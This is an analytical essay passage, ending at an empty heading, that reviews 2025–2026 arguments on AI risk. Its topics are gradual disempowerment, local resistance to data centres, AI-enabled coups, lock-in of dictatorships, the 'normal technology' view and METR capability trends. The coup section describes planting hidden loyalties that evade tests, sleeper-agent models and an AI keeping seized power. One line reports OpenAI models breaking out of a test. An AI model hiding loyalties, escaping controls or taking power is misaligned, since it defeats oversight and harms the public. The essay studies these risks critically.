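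Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

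Both accounts begin gradually but end differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever but no longer depend on people, which is closer to what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the institutions stop working, causing an unrecoverable collapse. Backup power and better cybersecurity would help against that collapse, but not help workers whom no employer needs. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators that share warnings about how harms combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

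Kasirzadeh makes a more convincing case that society could collapse than that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Her work is valuable to people on both sides of the debate because she treats surveillance, job losses and disinformation as possible causes of an existential catastrophe, instead of as a separate and lesser subject.

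### Where is the resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He credits them with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about machines. But he thinks they describe a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", which he finds implausible.

Jedlička first objects to how the two accounts treat feedback. Feedback can strengthen a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls, or counteract it, as a thermostat does. He finds only the strengthening kind in the two accounts, although people who see a danger coming may act to stop it. Their beliefs can alter events whether or not the beliefs are accurate. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widely believed warning about AI could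 instead prevent what it predicts.

Jedlička also thinks the argument overlooks conflict. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief, but many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a society that splits into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Personal relationships with AI could deepen the split, since some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will rebel against systems that seem to restrict their choices.

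Jedlička attributes both omissions to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers an image from a book on the history of war, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People in different places may decide differently. The European Union has strong worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Early decisions can also have lasting effects. The British parliament settled a dispute over railway track width in 1846, and he expects present choices about training data or the open release of models to have similarly long effects.

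From this he develops the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which runaway AI progress transforms the world. The social singularity is the point at which people's expectation of that event becomes strong enough to change how AI is developed, used or governed. It could happen before the technological singularity, and it could prevent it.

Jedlička overstates his complaint about feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account the state responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and revolution, and give reasons why each might stop working. A fairer criticism is that both accounts nearly always assume that resistance fails, and don't study when it succeeds. Jedlička doesn't explain when it succeeds either.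 He says that his framework is not a predictive model, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also sees no guarantee that societies will correct themselves when they face AI more intelligent than people.

### School bans and data-centre votes

Resistance to AI in American schools in 2026 is an example of the kind of corrective feedback that Jedlička says the gradual accounts leave out. On 2 September New York City announced a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covered nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total (Klein 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for all its pupils on the same day. Organised parents and teachers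 had a large part in this. New York's draft policy in March would have left most decisions to individual teachers, but after a backlash the head of the school system admitted that the draft "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, spread much further. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports more than 300 local moratoria in force in 45 states by early November. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher count that includes outright bans. On 3 November voters approved 33 of the 34 local measures that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would help them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 projects, worth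 about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the group counted another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months.

These events count against the idea that the public is passive. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their argument never denied that people have influence now. Protest works because mayors need votes and developers need building permits. Their argument is about what happens once AI has made voters and workers less necessary, which no election in 2026 could test.

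They could add that many of the restrictions look like stopgaps. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that data-centre moratoriums most often last one year, and that most are pauses while officials write standards. New York City still allows teachers to use AI and is running trials in high schools, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). The Los Angeles rule applies only to the district's own devices. Both cities also restricted ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's schools chief wanted to "embrace" it.

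Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise. A developer that solved those problems could win them over without slowing the spread of AI, and a project that one county rejects can move to another. The industry and the federal government are also pushing back. President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits in 2025, and in August 2026 he wrote that communities opposing data centres would end up "backwards and poor", a blunt version of the claim that those who resist will lose. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have begun to fight back and win. Similarly, in a simulation in Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity to govern from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not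 prevent it. However, its equations assume the self-reinforcing decline that Jedlička disputes, so the simulation illustrates the reply but is not evidence for it.

If this reply treats every successful restriction as a stopgap, no amount of resistance could count as evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues would need to accept lasting limits as evidence that they are wrong if the places that kept those limits did not fall behind. A few places have already gone beyond a pause. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over projects worth more than $450 million on a former car-factory site, and two communities in Kansas prohibited large data centres. The federal government has limited power to overrule such decisions because data centres usually need no federal permit, and Aton notes that hundreds of local governments are harder to lobby than a few statehouses.

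Resisting AI in schools is easier than refusing data centres, because a school district does not quickly lose pupils to a more automated rival. A county that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue and jobs that its neighbour may accept. Many of the moratoria on data centres expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Local governments will then have to decide whether to make them permanent, and they will know more about how much revenue and how many jobs they lose by refusing.

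## The argument that a few people could use AI to rule everyone else

Unlike gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled coup requires someone to plan it, most likely a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Davidson ranked such coups second only to AI takeover among the dangers of AI. He thought extra work on coups might do more good than extra work on takeover, because fewer people study coups.

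### Why coups need helpers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that a small force can beat a large army because most soldiers would rather not shoot their colleagues and want to end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem to be doing. So plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the generals together, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting.

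The same need for cooperation protects democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too, so a general who ordered them to surround Congress could not count on their obedience. Plotters who do take power still need cooperation to run the country. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one.

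Elected leaders can seize power more slowly, through an executive coup. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and removes one check after another until none is left. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades but was an authoritarian state by 2020. Such a leader may need fewer soldiers than a general does, but still needs prosecutors, police and election officials, and a cause that lets these officials feel they are doing the right thing.

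### Helpers who would not refuse

Advanced AI could do these people's work without their scruples. The simplest case is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to its boss. Suppose tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out illegal orders. The head of state would not have to hide anything, because armies have never expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the intent of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

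In civilian government, AI loyal to a leader would mostly speed up a gradual takeover. Officials who dislike an order can delay it, refuse it or tell a journalist, and the software that replaced them might do none of these things. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could search every opponent's tax returns and business permits and prosecute any violations found, without passing a new law.

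A company head would have to keep the loyalty secret. Forethought describes how this might work once AI does most of a company's engineering. The chief executive tells the AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, that model builds it into its successors, and one of the successors eventually designs weapons for the army. The weapons pass every test and show their loyalty only when given an order. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover. The plotter also risks exposure, which a president who publicly demands obedient robots does not. If anyone keeps a copy of the model, a new test could reveal the loyalty even five years later.

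The remaining danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the cost of the most advanced models to drive most developers out of the market, and expects the leading developer to pull further ahead once AI does AI research. A government might also merge the companies' work into one national project. Fewer people in that project would need access as AI replaced the researchers. Those who still had access could use the systems to plan political campaigns, find loopholes in a constitution or hack an army's autonomous weapons. They could also design new weapons and build them in automated factories, where no workers could raise the alarm.

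Restricting access to an AI model can be sensible and still concentrate power. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, was too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. Forethought recommends releasing hacking abilities in much the same order. But one company chose who got protection first, without any agreed public rules.

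Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the models of 2025. The military scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. A government that already has loyal police and only wants to watch its citizens more closely needs much less advanced technology.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

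It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with a lot of unrest also have more reason to buy. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is outside police control. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The industry also gained, with companies producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Some of the new products were for commercial customers.

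The weather comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of other things those local governments did at the same time, such as training more police. Officers also still had to act on what the cameras found. The study is good evidence that AI can make repression more effective, but the coup argument depends on AI making the police unnecessary, and the study is weak evidence for that.

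Newer work covers censorship and the courts. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked language models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were using AI throughout the criminal justice system, from street surveillance to courts and prisons. Neither study measured the effect on dissent. As a tool of political control, facial recognition does the most damage when it identifies people correctly, but its mistakes have also led to wrongful arrests, including in democracies.

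### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Outside auditors should search for such loyalties, with access to the training data and the model's internals, and security should be strong enough to stop a company's own executives. Armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Companies should also tell their staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties what their best systems can do. A more speculative proposal would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

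Some of these rules are difficult to write. "Obey the law" gives an AI system little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. A committee could interpret the rules for AI systems, but its members could then use that power to stage a coup themselves. A system that always refused to plant hidden loyalties couldn't help researchers who plant them to learn how to detect them. Guarding against coups can also conflict with other safety aims. A single national project might end the race between companies and protect its models better from theft, but Forethought would avoid one unless other risks make it necessary, because anyone trying to seize power would have only one organisation to capture.

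A powerful leader could abolish these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought accepts this but still expects the safeguards to help, because many usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. Nobody yet knows who will have that chance, so even powerful people have a reason to support limits now. Forethought also thought that contracts would be hard to undo because a government cannot alter a supplier's terms on its own, an idea the American government tested less than a year later.

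### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national-security work but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal warfare without human control. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, but the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

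President Trump then directed federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The courts have so far disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds.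 She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

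The government has a serious argument on its side. Voters choose a president and Congress to decide how to defend the country, and nobody elected Amodei. Anyone who worries that company heads could become too powerful should be uneasy when one sets conditions for the army. But a contract term allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and if Davidson is right, the law may not forbid a robot army that answers to the president alone. Anthropic's two prohibitions were the kind of contract term that Forethought recommends.

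The dispute suggests that such terms are a weak safeguard when only one supplier insists on them. The department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company for them and buy from another supplier. The August ruling left the department free to change suppliers, and a government lawyer said it would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The courts have been a better check so far, though they have been divided. The dispute is evidence of how a government may treat a company that tries to rule out mass surveillance or a coup in advance, but it is not evidence that the department planned either.

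### Would rivals, soldiers or the machines prevent it?

If a leader can use AI to plan a coup, opponents can use AI to stop it. Davidson and his co-authors largely agree, which is why they want many people to have access to strong systems. But an opposition with equally good AI might get excellent strategic advice from it and still be unable to install it in the army's robots or give it the legal authority of a government department. Competition therefore seems a better defence against a chief executive than against a president. Rivals may also fall behind. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and a lead of a few months could become very large if AI sped up its own development.

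A company would find it harder than a president to gain control of physical force. Davidson thinks an army will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems in many kinds of equipment, rather than hand all its weapons to one chatbot, and will have inspectors already looking for foreign sabotage. A company might find it impossible to plant a hidden loyalty in all those systems. A president already commands the army and has a claim to legitimacy, and might not need all its robots. If a tenth of them obeyed the president and the rest did nothing because their orders conflicted, that tenth could be enough. The president wouldn't have to shoot anyone, either. Drones could clear a demonstration and send people home, and after a few such evenings most people would conclude that resistance was pointless.

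This reply depends on how much of the army is automated. As long as people repair the drones and run the power stations, they can still refuse to do so. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

An AI that can seize a country for someone might also keep it for itself. Filan hoped this risk would deter companies, since a company that had built an AI with a hidden loyalty would know that AI can hide its aims, perhaps from the company too. He argued that even for an executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty, a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI takeover would be a terrible bet, given how comfortable the executive's life already was. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests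 than any outsider, and that it is easier for trainers to teach a model to pass tests they know than for a model to work out by itself how to pass tests it has never seen. He conceded that a coup would probably require the company to deploy its AI in the army faster than its rivals did, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so.

The risk of misalignment deters only people who fear it. An overconfident president could carry out a coup and then lose power to the machines, and the public would lose its freedom either way. Better alignment would not solve this problem, because a coup works best with AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Davidson accepts that coups might become more likely if everyone knew researchers had solved alignment.

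### From a long dictatorship to a permanent one

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why dictatorships have so far always ended. He was writing about governments that try to remake human nature and that killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main such governments did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

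Caplan thought totalitarian regimes were most vulnerable at succession, because a dictator's successor may not share the dictator's beliefs. A regime could shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer countries. He therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals. On Econlib (2008), he guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also considers the danger serious but, with great uncertainty, less likely than some other global catastrophes.

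AI might let a regime survive its ruler's death. Foreign intervention, the deaths of rulers and the arrival of new values have all made past institutions unstable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI with human-level abilities in every field could prevent most such instability. Computers could store a ruler's instructions in many places and repair any damaged copy. If engineers learned to copy minds, they could store the ruler's mind too, and AI officials could consult it about situations the ruler had never foreseen. Those officials would not age or lose faith in the ruler's aims. The paper concludes that such institutions could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It describes what would be technically possible, and the same methods could preserve a democracy.

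However, a durable regime is still far from permanent. The table gives the chance that a regime survives if its risk of falling is the same every year.

| Risk of falling each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

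If AI cut a dictatorship's yearly risk of collapse from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, the regime would probably outlive everyone born under it, but it would still be more likely than not to fall within 700 years. To have a reasonable chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut that risk to about 1 in a million. Better surveillance and more obedient police could plausibly achieve the first reduction. The second would require removing nearly every cause of collapse, which Finnveden and colleagues think is possible, barring a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by someone able to challenge the regime.

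There are reasons to doubt that such a regime would last. Repairing damaged data keeps the ruler's instructions unchanged, but thousands of years later, AI officials might not apply them as the ruler intended. Consulting a stored mind could help, but only if the officials told it the truth. Copies of one AI system also share its flaws, so they could all make the same mistake at once. A dictatorship in one country would still face foreign rivals. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the best AI could lead to control of the world, but that would require another conquest, which might fail.

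The regime would be most likely to fall at the beginning, while people still did essential work and other countries could still intervene. If AI then took over that work and the regime defeated its rivals, it might become so secure that it never fell. Whether a coup became permanent could therefore depend on what people did in its first few years.

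## The view that AI is a normal technology

A coup that relies on robot soldiers can't happen before an army buys the robots, and workers keep their bargaining power until employers automate their jobs. How soon either could happen depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into workplaces and institutions after its invention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, expect diffusion to take decades. They make their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

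"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" in a sense that includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet. It argues that AI is a tool, that people can and should keep control of it, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. It rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species whose development people can only watch.

The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and they don't attach probabilities to it. This limits its use as a rebuttal of the existential claim. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% risk also left a 95% chance that no catastrophe would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the most likely future even if the risk of catastrophe were higher than most people would tolerate.

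### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and finally, in diffusion, companies, laws and habits adapt to them. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives the example of a legal research tool. Building a better language model is invention, putting it inside the tool is innovation, and getting the tool used throughout law firms is diffusion.

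In his 2025 slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan explains that each stage has its own speed limit. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions, and a tool that is usually right may be of little use if nobody can tell when it is wrong. People also take time to learn new tools, and organisations take longer. Factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced a steam engine with a large motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around many small motors. Some institutions barely adapt at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

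Slow adoption can also slow invention. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly because developers needed cars on the road to learn about rare situations, but couldn't put many there until the cars could handle those situations safely. Narayanan expects this problem to become more common now that AI developers have used most of what models can learn from the internet.

Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, saying AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because radiologists still beat AI at some skill. The reason may be that their job involves more than a list of tasks.

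The history is persuasive, but unlike earlier technologies, AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, whereas an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and explain the result to the staff. This should ease some of the limits on how fast AI is adopted, though it does much less to overcome licensing laws, liability and a hospital's reluctance to let software make decisions.

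### Capability is not power

Fear of superintelligence often rests on a scale of intelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor consider misleading, with mice near the bottom, people further up and future AI far above them. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that people became powerful by making tools rather than by growing larger brains. They see AI as another such tool. They therefore think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

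Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at most tasks. Computers could far surpass people at chess because it rewards enormous amounts of calculation. But an election depends on events that nobody can foresee, and a skilled team with simple tools may already predict it about as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

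Chess also provides a counterexample. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but eventually the player stopped adding anything. Counting AI's abilities as human power makes sense while people direct the AI and contribute to the result. The existential claim is about what happens if they no longer do, and defining AI's abilities as human power can't rule that out.

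### Control with and without alignment

Discussions of AI safety often consider only two kinds of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor find both inadequate. The first is for developers to align the model and trust it to behave, but alignment training has proved brittle against people who want to misuse a model. The second is for a person to approve every action the model takes. Either that person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

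Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in methods that engineers already use, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. For example, a company that has an AI agent pay its invoices can give the agent access to only one account, a precaution known as least privilege. The company can also add a circuit breaker that freezes payments above a daily total, and have an auditor compare the payments with the deliveries. None of these measures depends on the agent's aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does in this way.

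Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, went further and wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test, suggests it is harder than that. A system that is good at breaking software can attack software controls, so the controls have to improve as the system does.

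### Resilience as a policy

People who expect superintelligence and people who expect a normal technology tend to want opposite policies, and neither group can prove the other wrong in time to settle policy. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that help whichever group is right. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They fear that policies designed for superintelligence would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

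*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, returns to the subject. When the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and fixed faults faster. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well. Resilience against an engineered disease would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Both measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

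Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but they concede in the reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, they rely instead on defenders keeping up with attackers, which they think will require investment that governments have so far mostly failed to make.

Resilience is a sensible answer to most of the harm AI could do, but it works less well for an existential catastrophe, from which by definition nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilient societies would stop a disaster long before that point, and they may well be right about a cyberattack or an epidemic. Resilience would be harder to count on against an army that obeys one person. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address the most direct route to an AI-enabled coup.

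### The condition of July 2026

Many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving, and some became more sympathetic to it after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because, as they explain in their guide, they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast. How good or bad one model is shouldn't change whether people agree with them. Their main claim is that a long chain of causes connects a new capability with its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. They consider this claim so modest that it is almost a tautology.

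The guide applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI that improved its own design would still face external limits, such as the need for real-world data, customers and permission, and could not remove them by becoming cleverer. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

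By the following summer Narayanan was making this admission in his opening argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement, for example, might cause. He said he wasn't very worried about this and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

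The condition makes the view easier to defend but less reassuring, because Hubinger and Amodei fear the same discontinuity that Narayanan now sets aside. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had raised this problem in May, after praising the original essay as one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how fast AI is improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI itself.

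### Longer and longer tasks

METR, an independent evaluator, has produced the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and how often an AI model succeeds at them. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, a model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model's estimated chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

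The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. The table shows how a 27-hour horizon would grow at that rate and at two slower ones.

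| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10.1 times | 272 hours | 6.8 |
| 4.2 months (average implied by the rise from 1 to 27 hours) | 7.2 times | 195 hours | 4.9 |
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 3.3 times | 89 hours | 2.2 |

The middle row is only approximate, because METR changed its tasks in between. Even the slowest rate would bring AI from tasks of a few days to tasks of a couple of weeks. Progress could still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, which calculated a tenfold yearly increase from earlier data, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of the companies' computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

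A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace an employee for 27 hours. The horizon is shorter if a user needs the model to succeed 80% of the time. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works, what the work costs, or whether any company would trust the result. Estimates at the upper end are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

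A computer can check the answers to most of the tasks, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other work might not have sped up as much. METR has begun to test models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. But METR found improvement on the tasks that are hard to score as well, so models may just take longer to get good at work that requires judgement.

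### A break in the loss curve

Developers first train a language model to predict text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki hoped companies could use such figures to agree on when to slow down.

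Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between used to shrink by 2% a year and now shrinks by 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

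This could be an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, or it could be OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The company then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and had plenty of spare computing power to use. On this account, the steep line should flatten again.

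Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The curve is a reason to watch the next few models closely, but it doesn't by itself show that recursive self-improvement has begun.

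### AI research inside Anthropic

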